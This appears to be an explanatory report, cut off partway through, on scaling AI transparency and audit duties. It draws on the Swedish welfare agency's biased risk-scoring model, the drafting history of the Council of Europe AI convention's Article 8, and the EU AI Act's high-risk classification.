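# Fitting AI transparency and audit duties to the setting, and the place of transparency among governance principles

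## What transparency, auditability and oversight mean

Laws and standards for artificial intelligence (AI) may require organisations that build or use AI systems to tell people when a system is in use, document its development, test it, keep logs, let a person overrule it, or open it to outside inspectors. Few of these duties apply equally to every system. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a draft engineering standard, compares a vehicle's autopilot with a program that recommends music. A fault in the music program is unlikely to endanger anyone's life, so a safety certifier can accept much weaker evidence about it.

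The first question is how open a given use of AI should be and how much it should be checked. The second is whether openness is a principle in its own right, binding even where no oversight body exists to use the information, or a means of control, valuable to the extent that it lets someone check a system and correct it. The answers depend on a few words that specialists use in conflicting senses.

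### The basic terms

Transparency means making information about an AI system, its use or its governance available to the people who need it. The international standard *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines it in nearly the same way, as stakeholders receiving relevant information about the system. Winfield and colleagues add that the information must be honest, bear on the causes of what the system did, and come in a form that is meaningful to the recipient. A technical annex given to a benefit claimant would not meet the last condition.

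*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "transparency" more narrowly, to mean only full disclosure to the public, so a confidential filing with a regulator doesn't count. In the wider sense, such a filing is transparency towards a single reader. The paper's argument that transparency alone cannot support well-founded trust in the most capable systems is therefore about the limits of publication.

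Explainability is the ability to give a person understandable reasons for a system's output. Chen (2024), in *AI Governance Roundtable #2*, a report on a discussion among officials, companies and academics in Singapore, gives the example of Alice, whose bank uses an AI system to assess loan applications and rejects hers without comment. The bank is being transparent if it discloses that it uses such a system and what data went into it. But Alice still does not know which factors counted most against her, so she cannot improve her chances or spot a bias. Writers disagree on whether explainability is part of transparency. Winfield and colleagues make it a subset of transparency, and the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the official commentary on a treaty that puts transparency and oversight in one article, treats it as an aspect of transparency. Chen separates the two, which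 is more useful because the bank can perform one duty and neglect the other.

An audit is a structured check of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in a reported finding. Brundage and colleagues place it alongside related activities, including verification and evaluation. Verification confirms that a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it, so it can produce a number without a verdict. For example, testing how often a model misreads X-rays is an evaluation. The test becomes part of an audit when a reviewer compares the rate with a required maximum and reports whether the model meets it.

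A system is auditable if a reviewer can use it and its records to check claims about it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) says this depends on documentation, traceable data and access to logs. It argues that a system can be auditable without being transparent or explainable, though both make an auditor's work easier.

Oversight covers the people, bodies and procedures that monitor a system and can intervene. The Council of Europe defines it more broadly, including audit programmes and supervisory authorities but also ethical guidelines, public consultations and education. Because a guideline cannot halt a system, the question about control needs a stricter term, control mechanism, for any arrangement with the power to stop, correct or sanction, such as a regulator, a court, an approval step or a human override. Human oversight is the part of oversight done by a person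 supervising the system in operation. Amoroso, in *Is there a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention*, distinguishes this direct review of individual outputs from institutional oversight, such as independent audits and review boards.

### A case in which they came apart

In 2013 the Swedish Social Insurance Agency introduced a machine-learning system that gave benefit applicants a risk score. A high enough score automatically triggered an investigation, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. The agency used the system for temporary parental allowance, which compensates parents who stay home from work with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports (2024), an investigative newsroom working with the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, described parents who could not afford basic essentials.

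The public learned very little about the system. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* describes three years of refusals that began with a freedom-of-information request in October 2021. As a test, the reporters once asked for information the agency had already published in its annual reports, and the agency replied that it was confidential.

The ISF, an independent inspectorate that supervises the agency, had nevertheless audited the model and concluded in 2018 that it did not treat claimants equally. The agency disputed the analysis and rejected the conclusion. It later designed its own fairness procedure, and when Lighthouse Reports applied that procedure to the inspectorate's data, the model qualified as fit for use. The thresholds were so loose that the model could have selected nearly four times as many women as men and still passed. The same data supported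 opposite verdicts under different criteria, so the definition of an audit has to include the criteria.

The inspectorate had also kept its data, which made a second check possible. The records covered 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017, along with the outcome of each case. The model had picked 5,082 of them, and the agency had drawn the other 1,047 at random. Such records are valuable to an auditor because the random group shows how often different kinds of claimant make mistakes when no model does the selecting. Lighthouse Reports found that the model selected women more than 1.5 times as often as men, although women in the random sample made no more mistakes than men. Among claimants who had made no mistake, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be flagged as those with a Swedish background. The reporters never saw the code or the list of input variables.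 The system was therefore auditable for unequal outcomes, even though it remained closed to the public and the data could not explain why the model had chosen a particular claimant.

The agency said it also had human oversight. It told the newsroom that wrongful selection did no harm because a human investigator always makes the final decision. An investigator can clear an individual claimant, but someone who reviews one file at a time can't easily tell whether the selection of files is skewed.

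Institutional oversight with legal force came last. Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025, and its letter to the agency, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, lists the newsroom's article among the reasons. According to IMY's decision, the agency replied on 5 September that it had withdrawn the machine-learning profile just over a month earlier. IMY closed the case in November on the ground that any risks had ceased. The sequence suggests that publicity prompted the inquiry and that the inquiry led the agency to stop using the model. But the agency told Computer Weekly that it had stopped in order to assess whether the profile complied with the European Union's new AI regulation.

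A system can also be transparent without being auditable. A company may publish a model's code and trained parameters, while an office that uses the model keeps no log of what it asked or how it acted on the answers. Anyone can then inspect the model, but an auditor has no record of how the office treated last year's applicants.

### Who owes information, and to whom

Most duties to inform fall on the provider, which develops a system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in a particular setting. One organisation can be both. Chen describes a chain in which developers inform deployers and regulators, and deployers in turn inform users and regulators. This chain reflects what each actor knows, since the provider knows what data it trained the model on and the deployer knows what decision the output is used for.

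Chen's users are people who interact with an AI product, which excludes the Swedish parents, who never interacted with the model that scored them. The parents are affected persons, meaning that others use a system's output about them, whether or not they use the system themselves. A full list of readers has to include affected persons, along with the auditor and the general public.

| Reader | What the reader has to decide | What helps |
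|---|---|---|
| Operator, who works with the output | Whether to rely on it this time | Known limits and typical errors, the meaning of a score, a way to overrule it |
| Affected person | Whether to accept or contest a decision | Notice that a system played a part, the main factors, a route to human review |
| Regulator | Whether the organisation obeys the law | Evidence on data protection, performance, discrimination and known risks |
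| Auditor | Whether a particular claim holds | Logs, technical documentation, test materials, sometimes source code |
| Public | Whether this use of AI is acceptable at all | The system's existence and purpose, its overall results |

These needs differ in kind as well as amount. Winfield and colleagues imagine an elderly person with a care robot who wants to ask it "why did you do that?" and get a plain answer. After an accident with the same robot, an investigator wants a detailed record of events, like that from an aircraft's flight recorder, and has little use for the robot's conversational answers. In interviews for *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), builders of systems that combine several AI agents similarly distinguished between transparency for developers, for users and for governance. Transparency for governance included licence checks and controls on consent to data use.

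Giving every reader all the information would not solve the problem. Chen points out that doctors prescribed aspirin long before anyone fully understood how it works; patients needed to know the dose and the precautions. Aula and Erkkilä (2024), in *AI and transparency*, warn that the volume of data can hide what is relevant to the algorithm, and that most citizens lack the knowledge or resources to challenge an algorithmic decision. The public therefore gets much of the benefit of disclosure through expert readers, such as the Swedish inspectorate and the reporters who obtained its data.

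### Why AI strains older disclosure rules

Rules written for earlier products tend to assume that the maker understands the product, that it stays the same after sale, and that it has a known purpose. These assumptions are less reliable for AI. Aula and Erkkilä, following the sociologist Jenna Burrell, distinguish opacity caused by an organisation's secrecy, by the reader's lack of technical skill, and by machine-learning models themselves. A legal order can overcome secrecy and an expert can supply the skill, but the Council of Europe acknowledges that often even the designers cannot trace how a system reached a particular output. Secrecy still causes much of the opacity. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores the openness of companies that develop large general-purpose models, the average fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, though new indicators and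 newly included companies make the two figures hard to compare. AI systems also change after release, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company adjusts the model or its users change their habits. A general-purpose model can be used in a school, a bank and a benefits office at once, so its developer cannot describe the risks of every setting in advance.

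### What it means to scale a duty

Scaling a duty means adjusting it to the context: the system's purpose, where it is used, who uses it, whom it affects, and what decision its output informs. Legislators often do this by sorting systems into risk tiers that determine the duties. A rule can vary in whom it covers, what they must do, and how thoroughly and how often someone checks.

Coverage is the bluntest of these choices, because an organisation outside the rule has no duties under it. Aula and Erkkilä report that France expects public bodies to describe publicly the algorithms they use in decisions. A private insurer using an identical algorithm would fall outside that rule. Brundage and colleagues instead base coverage on capability, proposing audits for developers whose systems are no more than a year behind the state of the art.

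Those covered by a rule can have to provide anything from a one-line notice to a full technical file. The draft standard that Winfield and colleagues describe has a separate scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The same robot could therefore reach level 4 for accident investigators and level 1 for the wider public. Level 1 required what a well-designed system of the time would already provide, while some higher levels required solutions that researchers had not yet found.

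An audit is deeper the less the auditor takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and judge the top two not yet feasible. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies, while at the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

How often something should be checked depends on how fast it changes. The same proposal combines periodic deep reviews of matters that change slowly, such as a company's governance, with continuous automated monitoring of behaviour that can change at any time. It also calls for a fresh review after a major release or serious incident. Each finding would state its assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer held.

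A rule-maker can set these four separately, and the Swedish case shows why that matters. The agency defended its secrecy by arguing that claimants who knew how the model worked could evade it. That may well be true of the input variables, but it would justify limiting only what the public receives, not how deeply or how often an inspectorate examines the model. The argument is even weaker for results broken down by group, because nobody can change their country of birth to avoid an investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports, the agency declined to explain how publishing such figures would help anyone to cheat.

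## How governance texts place transparency, and the treaty clause that joined it to oversight

Transparency is the most common entry on lists of AI principles. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, a 2019 paper by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich, compared 84 documents from governments, companies and other bodies. Transparency appeared in 73 of them and justice or fairness in 68, while no principle appeared in all 84. The researchers counted explainability, disclosure and several related terms as transparency, which raised its total. The guidelines also disagreed about what transparency meant and why it mattered.

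The number shows how popular transparency is, but not whether drafters wanted it for its own sake or so that someone with the power to act could use what was disclosed. Where they placed transparency in their texts, and which principles they put beside it, give some evidence of their purpose.

### Where the lists put it

The AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, list transparency and explainability (principle 1.3) separately from accountability (principle 1.5). Governments adopted the principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. But one stated purpose of principle 1.3 is to give people harmed by an AI system enough information to challenge its output, which requires someone to hear the challenge. Other purposes, such as making people aware that they are dealing with an AI system, don't require this.

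UNESCO's 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* also treats transparency and explainability separately from human oversight and from accountability. It describes transparency and explainability as often a precondition for protecting human rights, and adds that their level should fit the system's context and impact. The British government's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, lists "appropriate transparency and explainability" as one of five principles, with the word "appropriate" indicating that the degree of transparency should depend on the setting. Accountability and governance form another principle, and contestability and redress a third. The white paper created no new legal duties and left existing regulators to apply the principles in their own fields.

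Other texts group transparency with accountability, or with lawfulness and fairness. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists "accountable and transparent" as a single characteristic of a trustworthy system, on the grounds that accountability presupposes transparency. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, requires an organisation to handle personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently towards the person concerned. A separate paragraph of the article covers accountability and requires the organisation to be able to show that it complies.

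The 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, from the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, put traceability (a record of the data and processes behind a decision) under transparency and auditability under accountability. Traceability and auditability are hard to separate in practice. In the Swedish benefits case, the same records made the model's selections traceable and open to audit.

Where a governance text places transparency is a poor guide to how much control the text provides. NIST's framework ties transparency to accountability, but it is voluntary. The GDPR groups transparency with lawfulness and fairness, yet supervisory authorities can fine organisations that breach Article 5, and the Swedish authority opened its inquiry into the benefits model under this regulation. The power to correct comes from other provisions in the law, wherever transparency is placed. The Council of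 Europe's AI convention put transparency and oversight into one binding sentence, and it too has to be judged by whether its other provisions give that power.

### Five versions of one clause

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. It negotiated its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* with the EU and non-member states including the United States, Canada and Japan.

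Drafting started with the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft*, which the chair of the negotiating committee proposed in June 2022. The *Revised Zero Draft* followed in January 2023, and the *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in July 2023. The Council of Europe published the outcome of a second reading on 18 December 2023, and ministers adopted the final text in May 2024. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) quotes the adopted article and traces its history.

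| Version | Position | What states must have in place | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Article 5(6), one item in a list of ten | Where appropriate, oversight mechanisms, with transparency and auditability requirements | Risks from the context of design, development and application |
| January 2023 | Article 15, a principle with its own heading | Oversight mechanisms, with transparency and auditability requirements | Risks from the context of application |
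| July 2023 | Article 7 | Oversight mechanisms, with transparency requirements | Design, development, use and decommissioning |
| December 2023 | Article 7(1) | Transparency and oversight requirements | Activities within the lifecycle |
| May 2024, adopted | Article 8 | Transparency and oversight requirements, including for identifying AI-generated content | Activities within the lifecycle |

In June 2022 the words "where appropriate" let a state decide that some systems needed none of these safeguards. For the rest, the level of safeguards depended on risks from the whole context in which people designed, developed and applied the system. For example, a state could have required more openness about a hospital's diagnostic tool because doctors used it on emergency patients, or because its developer had trained it on badly documented records.

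The January 2023 version made the clause firmer by removing "where appropriate" and giving it an article of its own, but looser by letting states comply "in accordance with" their domestic law. It also named only the context of application, which tied the duty more closely to the place of use than any other version did. The convention as a whole still applied to design and development, so a state could demand documents about the training data. But how much it had to demand now depended on the risks on the ward, and the poor records mattered only through their effect there.

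The July 2023 draft dropped auditability. It also weakened the duty to ensure that requirements were in place to a duty to take appropriate measures to ensure it. But the clause again covered design and development, and it covered decommissioning for the first time. An asterisk beside the article marks it as a proposal that the chair had drafted and the committee had not yet discussed. The chair wrote it after a first reading of the January text and may have been responding to objections, but the draft doesn't explain the changes.

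The loss matters because an oversight body that cannot check an organisation's claims against records has to take its word for them. Another article of the same draft restored part of the idea. The January version had required states to ensure that the use of a system was recorded and, where appropriate, communicated to the people concerned. In July the Council of Europe added that the records should also go to bodies with legal authority to see them. Article 14 of the adopted treaty, on remedies, keeps this provision, but only for systems that could significantly affect human rights. Stoyanova points out that Article 14 does not specify what counts as significant or who decides.

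The December 2023 draft merged "oversight mechanisms" and "transparency requirements" into "transparency and oversight requirements". The change matters because a mechanism is a body or procedure that does something, while a requirement can be a rule that an organisation applies to itself, so a state might meet an oversight requirement by telling companies to appoint an internal reviewer. The verb also changed again, to "adopt or maintain measures", so a state could rely on laws it already had. A second paragraph, still in square brackets because states had not agreed on it, would have required measures for the detection and transparency of AI-generated content. In the adopted Article 8, this became a closing phrase about identifying such content.

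The proposed wording changed in other ways besides that addition. Drafters added auditability and later removed it, removed the context of design and later restored it, and deleted the reference to mechanisms. The drafts therefore do not support Stoyanova, who finds no other change and infers that the article was not contentious. It is not known whether states argued over any of these changes, because the drafting sessions were confidential and the Council of Europe does not publish national positions.

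As the drafts came to pair transparency with oversight in one clause, they gave the bodies responsible for oversight less power and defined them more vaguely. The June 2022 draft called for independent national supervisory authorities and for procedures to suspend or ban a system. According to Stoyanova, the January draft removed bans from the authorities' procedures, the July draft replaced "authorities" with "mechanisms", and the December draft no longer required them to supervise as well as oversee. Article 26 of the adopted treaty still requires each state to have at least one independent and impartial mechanism with the powers, expertise and resources for its task, but it does not list those powers.

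### What commenters wanted in 2022

The Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft* (2022) records early reactions to the June text. The International Commission of Jurists, a human-rights organisation of judges and lawyers, welcomed the reference to oversight mechanisms but objected that nothing required them to be independent. It cited a 2010 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the mere risk of political influence is enough to hinder a data protection authority's independent work. The Commission proposed adding "independent" and "transparent" to the description of the mechanisms. Article 26 of the treaty did include independence, though the comments cannot show whether this proposal was the reason.

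ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, was more concerned with affected persons. It argued that much of the debate was about whether a system was technically opaque to its developer, when the more basic issue was whether lay people had any legal guarantee of finding out that AI was affecting them. It wanted to delete "where appropriate" from the duty to record a system's use and inform the people concerned. It also wanted a formal process and a time limit whenever a state restricted these rights. ALLAI thought consumer groups and other organisations could help lay people understand technical information. The reporters in Sweden did something similar with the inspectorate's data.

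The treaty moved away from ALLAI's position. The drafts of June 2022, January 2023 and July 2023 all included a right to know that one is interacting with an AI system, although the July draft made an exception where this was obvious. Under the adopted Article 15, states need only "seek to ensure" that people are notified, "as appropriate for the context". Stoyanova objects that someone who never learns a system was used can't subject it to scrutiny, in court or elsewhere. The Swedish parents would fall outside Article 15 because it covers only people interacting with AI systems. They could be notified only under the documentation rules in Article 14 or under national law.

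Microsoft took a third position, arguing that lawmakers should first decide what a transparency requirement is for, because large volumes of technical information would do little to show whether a system was performing fairly or safely, and could create privacy and security problems. For high-risk systems in the public sector, it proposed publishing a summary of the impact assessment, covering the system's use, roughly how it works, and its risks and safeguards. It based this proposal on Amsterdam's public register of algorithms. Such a summary suits the general public well, but it would not have exposed the Swedish model's unequal selection, because that took case-level data.

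Japan's comments came closest to the eventual outcome. They listed provisions that Japan found too ambitious or doubtful in practice, including the duty to inform people about AI in decisions that affect them and to offer human review, the right to know that one is dealing with a machine, and every paragraph on national supervisory authorities. The list did not include Article 5(6). Of the provisions relevant here, the general clause on transparency and oversight survived, while the specific ones were weakened or removed. One state's list cannot explain that result, but governments would understandably find a general clause easier to accept, since it leaves them to decide what it requires.

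None of these commenters asked for transparency to become a separate principle. The Council of Europe's own committee on democracy and governance came closest, suggesting that openness about the use of AI, together with explainability, might serve as guiding principles for public debate on the subject. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the negotiators' plenary of September 2022 doesn't identify anyone who did either. It mentions questions about what the principles meant and how they related to each other. It also mentions that some delegations proposed reviewing the principles' ranking, since some might matter more than others, but it names neither the delegations nor the principles they had in mind.

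However, silence at that meeting is weak evidence of agreement. The EU told the other delegations that neither the European Commission nor any member state could take an official position on the draft until the EU had decided on a negotiating mandate. At the meeting, the drafting also passed to a group open only to potential parties, so later requests would have been made in private.

Observers who saw transparency as a separate principle seem not to have minded its pairing with oversight. In *First thoughts on the revised zero draft* (2023), Global Partners Digital, a human-rights organisation that followed the talks, welcomed the January article on transparency and oversight as in line with the OECD and UNESCO texts, both of which list transparency by itself.

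In 2020 the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which is made up of members of national parliaments, endorsed five ethical principles for AI, including transparency. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Assembly's legal affairs committee, Ævarsdóttir (2024) found that the treaty text reflected most of them. The report proposed many amendments, including powers for the oversight mechanisms to investigate and to act on complaints. The committee was worried about what the overseers could do and whom the treaty covered, and none of the amendments concerned Article 8.

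### One article, two principles

Article 8 has one heading and one sentence, but the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report treats it as containing two principles. Paragraph 56 justifies both on the grounds that AI systems can be complex, opaque, adaptable and to some degree autonomous, and so need safeguards that ordinary software may not. Paragraphs 57 to 62 cover transparency, and paragraphs 63 to 65 cover oversight, which the report calls "the second principle".

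Transparency here means that a system's workings and governance should be understandable and accessible to the appropriate "AI actors", who include those who build and run systems, and to other interested people "where necessary and appropriate". The amount and form of the information depend on the type of system, its context and role, and the reader's background. The information can include the system's purpose and known limits, where its data came from, how developers trained and tested it, and what they did about its risks. Transparency serves as a means here, since such information, according to paragraph 57, helps to ensure accountability and enables people to contest a system's use or results.

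Paragraph 59 adds a use of transparency that depends less on any authority. It suggests labels and watermarks, which embed a recognisable signature in a system's output, so that people are not deceived about what a human made. A viewer who sees a label on a synthetic video can discount the video without a regulator or a right of appeal. The suggestion applies only if the techniques are available and have proved effective, and it has to take account of the type of content.

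Paragraphs 60 and 61 add explainability and interpretability. Interpretability is how well experts and lay people can understand how a system arrives at its outputs. The drafters consider explanation especially important in health care, finance, immigration, border services and criminal justice.

The commentary gives a modest example of an explanation, a list of the factors that a system takes into account. Such a list would not have helped Alice, the rejected loan applicant in Chen's example, because it would not show which factor counted against her. The commentary also accepts that technical limits will sometimes make transparency a matter of degree.

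States must also weigh disclosure against other interests. Paragraph 62 lists privacy, trade secrets, national security, the rights of third parties, public order and the independence of judges, and says that the balance may not alter existing human-rights law. It doesn't distinguish disclosure to the public from disclosure to an inspector, although trade secrets and the Swedish agency's fear of evasion are much weaker reasons to withhold information from an inspector.

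The commentary defines oversight broadly, and paragraph 64 suggests protecting whistleblowers inside AI companies as one option in some cases. The December 2023 draft contained a full bracketed article on whistleblowers, and Ævarsdóttir wanted a binding version in the treaty, but only the commentary's suggestion remains. Under paragraph 65, states "are encouraged" to make sure that systems allow effective and reliable oversight, including by humans. The drafters separate the general principle in Article 8 from the firm obligation in Article 26 to set up an oversight mechanism, so an ethics code might count as oversight under Article 8 but couldn't satisfy Article 26.

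Paragraph 69 adds a third element, accountability and responsibility (the subject of Article 9), which it describes as "inseparable from the principle of transparency and oversight". It therefore treats transparency and oversight as one principle, while paragraphs 57 and 63 treat them as two. Its reasoning is that people who understand how a system works can more easily trace a harm to whoever is responsible for it.

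This is an argument that accountability needs transparency. It doesn't show that transparency is worthless where nobody can be held to account, and the passage on labelling suggests that it still has value there. The commentary therefore gives some support to both sides of the dispute over whether transparency should stand alone, which is covered in a later section.

A clearer Explanatory Report would not have settled the matter either, because the report is, by its own terms, not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. Stoyanova regards it as a supplementary aid, useful because the drafters negotiated it together with the treaty. The binding wording is in Article 8, which mentions neither explainability nor auditability.

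### What states and companies have to do

Article 8 requires each state that joins the treaty to ensure that "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and ..." exist for activities throughout a system's life. This duty covers systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A state with no such requirements for police use of AI, for example, would be in breach. If a state does have requirements, whether it complies depends largely on the meaning of "adequate", which the treaty does not define.

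States also choose their instruments. According to the Council of Europe, they may pass new laws, rely on existing ones such as data protection or anti-discrimination law, or use administrative or even non-binding measures. Under the commentary on Article 1, each state should first assess the risks in a given context, taking account of unequal power between the organisations that use AI and the people affected. A state therefore cannot declare its current law sufficient without this assessment. Measures must then vary with the severity and probability of the harm.

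The treaty contains no risk tiers. The June 2022 draft singled out systems with "significant" and "unacceptable" levels of risk, but the negotiators dropped these categories early on. The Council of Europe has developed a separate method, HUDERIA, to help states assess the risk.

For a benefits agency like Sweden's, Article 8 would require the state to have some rules on openness about a profiling model and some arrangement for overseeing it. There is a good case for making those rules stricter than the ones for an office scheduling tool, because benefits decisions can seriously affect people's lives. But Article 8 alone would not entitle a parent to an explanation or an inspectorate to the model's code. Stoyanova thinks the article is valuable partly because it can guide courts and lawmakers as they work out what existing human-rights law requires of AI. That is plausible, but the article's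 effect would then depend on decisions they have yet to make.

Companies have no direct duties under the treaty, and its effect on them depends on whether they act for a public authority. If a company runs an AI system on behalf of one, for example under a contract to screen benefit claims, the state must apply the convention to that activity in full. For all other private activity, the state must "address" the risks and declare how it will do so. It can apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures", which according to the Explanatory Report may include voluntary ones. The state can change its declaration at any time. Alice's bank, a private lender acting for itself, might therefore face a legal duty of transparency in one country and a voluntary code in another.

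This was a retreat from the June 2022 draft, which applied regardless of whether a public or private actor was involved. Ævarsdóttir called the final arrangement a significant loophole, since private companies develop and deploy many AI systems, and urged all Council of Europe member states to declare that the treaty applies fully to companies. According to the report, the drafting group settled some of the last compromises on scope so late that the plenary had no time for proper debate. Stoyanova is less pessimistic, and reads the treaty as obliging even a state that chooses "other appropriate measures" to deal with private-sector risks, much as the European Convention on Human Rights already requires states to protect people from one another. On that reading, the two options may differ less in law than they appear to, but it is still harder to tell whether a state has complied if it relies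 on a voluntary scheme, because such a scheme sets few fixed duties.

A state need not apply the treaty to AI activities that protect its national security interests, although it must still follow other international law. The treaty does cover ordinary policing. It also excludes national defence and research on systems not yet available for use, but the research exclusion does not apply if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

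The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. When Stoyanova's article appeared in December 2025, eleven member states had signed, as had the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Uruguay and Israel. None had ratified it, so Article 8 did not then bind any state as treaty law.

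## How a setting is turned into a level of risk

The Council of Europe's treaty leaves each state to decide how serious a setting is. Public bodies have developed three ways to do this. The European Union's AI Act compares a system's purpose with a list of uses, Canada's federal government adds up points from a questionnaire, and HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's own method, has a team judge the possible harms in stages.

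An invented example helps compare the methods, and later sections return to it. A benefits office buys a model that reads incoming letters and sends each one to the right team, such as parental allowance, appeals or changes of address. A year later, the office has the same model read new claims and flag any that resemble past cases of fraud. A human investigator reviews each flagged claim and decides what to do. The software and the people who write in are the same, but a mistake that used to send a letter to the wrong team can now put an honest family under investigation.

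### The EU's list of high-risk uses

*SCITUS* (Etemad, 2026), a compliance framework for Canadian organisations, describes the AI Act as having four levels of risk. The Act prohibits uses that pose an unacceptable risk, such as some kinds of social scoring. High-risk uses must meet strict requirements, and limited-risk uses carry duties to inform people. Minimal-risk uses, such as spam filters, have only voluntary codes. The levels can overlap, since a high-risk system that talks to the public may also have to disclose that it is a machine.

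A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. Under Annex I, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and existing safety law requires an outside body to assess the product. Since the 2026 amendments, a component that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

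The route through use depends on Annex III, which names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system in one of these areas can be high-risk by this route only if its specific use is listed under that area, and the list is exhaustive until the Commission formally amends it.

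The provider defines the system's intended purpose and compares it with the list before selling the system or putting it into service. Having a human reviewer doesn't change the classification, because the European Commission treats human oversight as a duty that comes with high-risk status, not as a way to avoid it. The Swedish benefits agency said in its defence that an investigator always made the final decision, but that would not have kept its model out of the high-risk class.

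A provider whose system matches an entry in Annex III can still exempt it under Article 6(3), on the theory that some systems have no material influence on the decision. The system has to meet one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade the pupil is applying for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by pointing out contradictions in a completed report.
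- It detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions that a case handler needs.

A system that profiles people cannot be exempted. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or economic situation.

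Small differences in what a tool does can determine whether it is exempt or high-risk. In the Commission's examples, a chatbot that tells a case handler the applicant's age is exempt, while one that answers legal questions about the applicant's case is high-risk. A tool that summarises medical reports is exempt as long as the case handler has to review the relevant information before deciding. This condition is fragile because people use summaries to avoid reading the full reports, and a summary that leaves out one diagnosis could change the outcome.

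The provider itself decides whether an exemption applies. It must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database before the system goes on the market, and national authorities can ask to see the reasoning. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, kept this registration but deleted two entries from the form, including the provider's short summary of its grounds for the exemption. The public can therefore see which condition a provider relied on, but not why the provider thought the system met it.

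The Act accounts for an individual deployer's setting mainly through the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance must carry one out before they first use most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. They describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it will affect, what harm it could do them, who will supervise the system, and what they will do if the harm occurs. The EU's AI Office must supply a template questionnaire, and the 2026 amendments let deployers reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment.

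This assessment applies only to systems already classified as high-risk, so it doesn't determine the level of risk. If a provider wrongly exempts its product, the office that buys it has no duty under Article 27 to assess how the product could affect claimants.

### When the EU rules apply

The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

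| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| General date for the Act, including duties to inform people | 2 August 2026 |
| New prohibitions on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were in use before the rules applied | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

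High-risk systems already on the market or in use when their rules start to apply are also exempt until their design changes significantly. The European Union set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities, but none for those meant for private users. A benefits agency with a model like Sweden's could therefore keep using it unchanged for more than two years after the rules for new systems begin. Alice's bank could keep using an old credit-scoring model indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design didn't change significantly. Other laws, including data protection law, would still apply to both.

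### The benefits office under the EU list

An entry in Annex III (European Union, 2024) covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The office's first use, routing letters, does neither, and the Commission gives a similar example of a system outside this entry, a tool that merely indicates which body or person should assess an application. The first use is therefore not high-risk. That status would be harder to defend if the model also ranked the letters by how useful or credible they seemed, because the Commission doesn't accept such value judgements as narrow procedural tasks.

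Flagging benefit claims for possible fraud is high-risk. The Commission describes almost the same case, a system that looks for signs of fraud in applications for sickness benefits and passes some of them to a human case handler. It reasons that a flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. If the model predicts how likely claimants are to be dishonest, it also profiles them, which rules out every exemption. Annex III's exception for detecting financial fraud applies only to its entry on credit scoring, not to public benefits.

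When several components together influence a decision about a person, the Commission treats them as one system and classifies the whole. If the routing function's output fed the fraud flags, the office could not exclude it from that classification by calling it a separate module.

### Canada's questionnaire and its arithmetic

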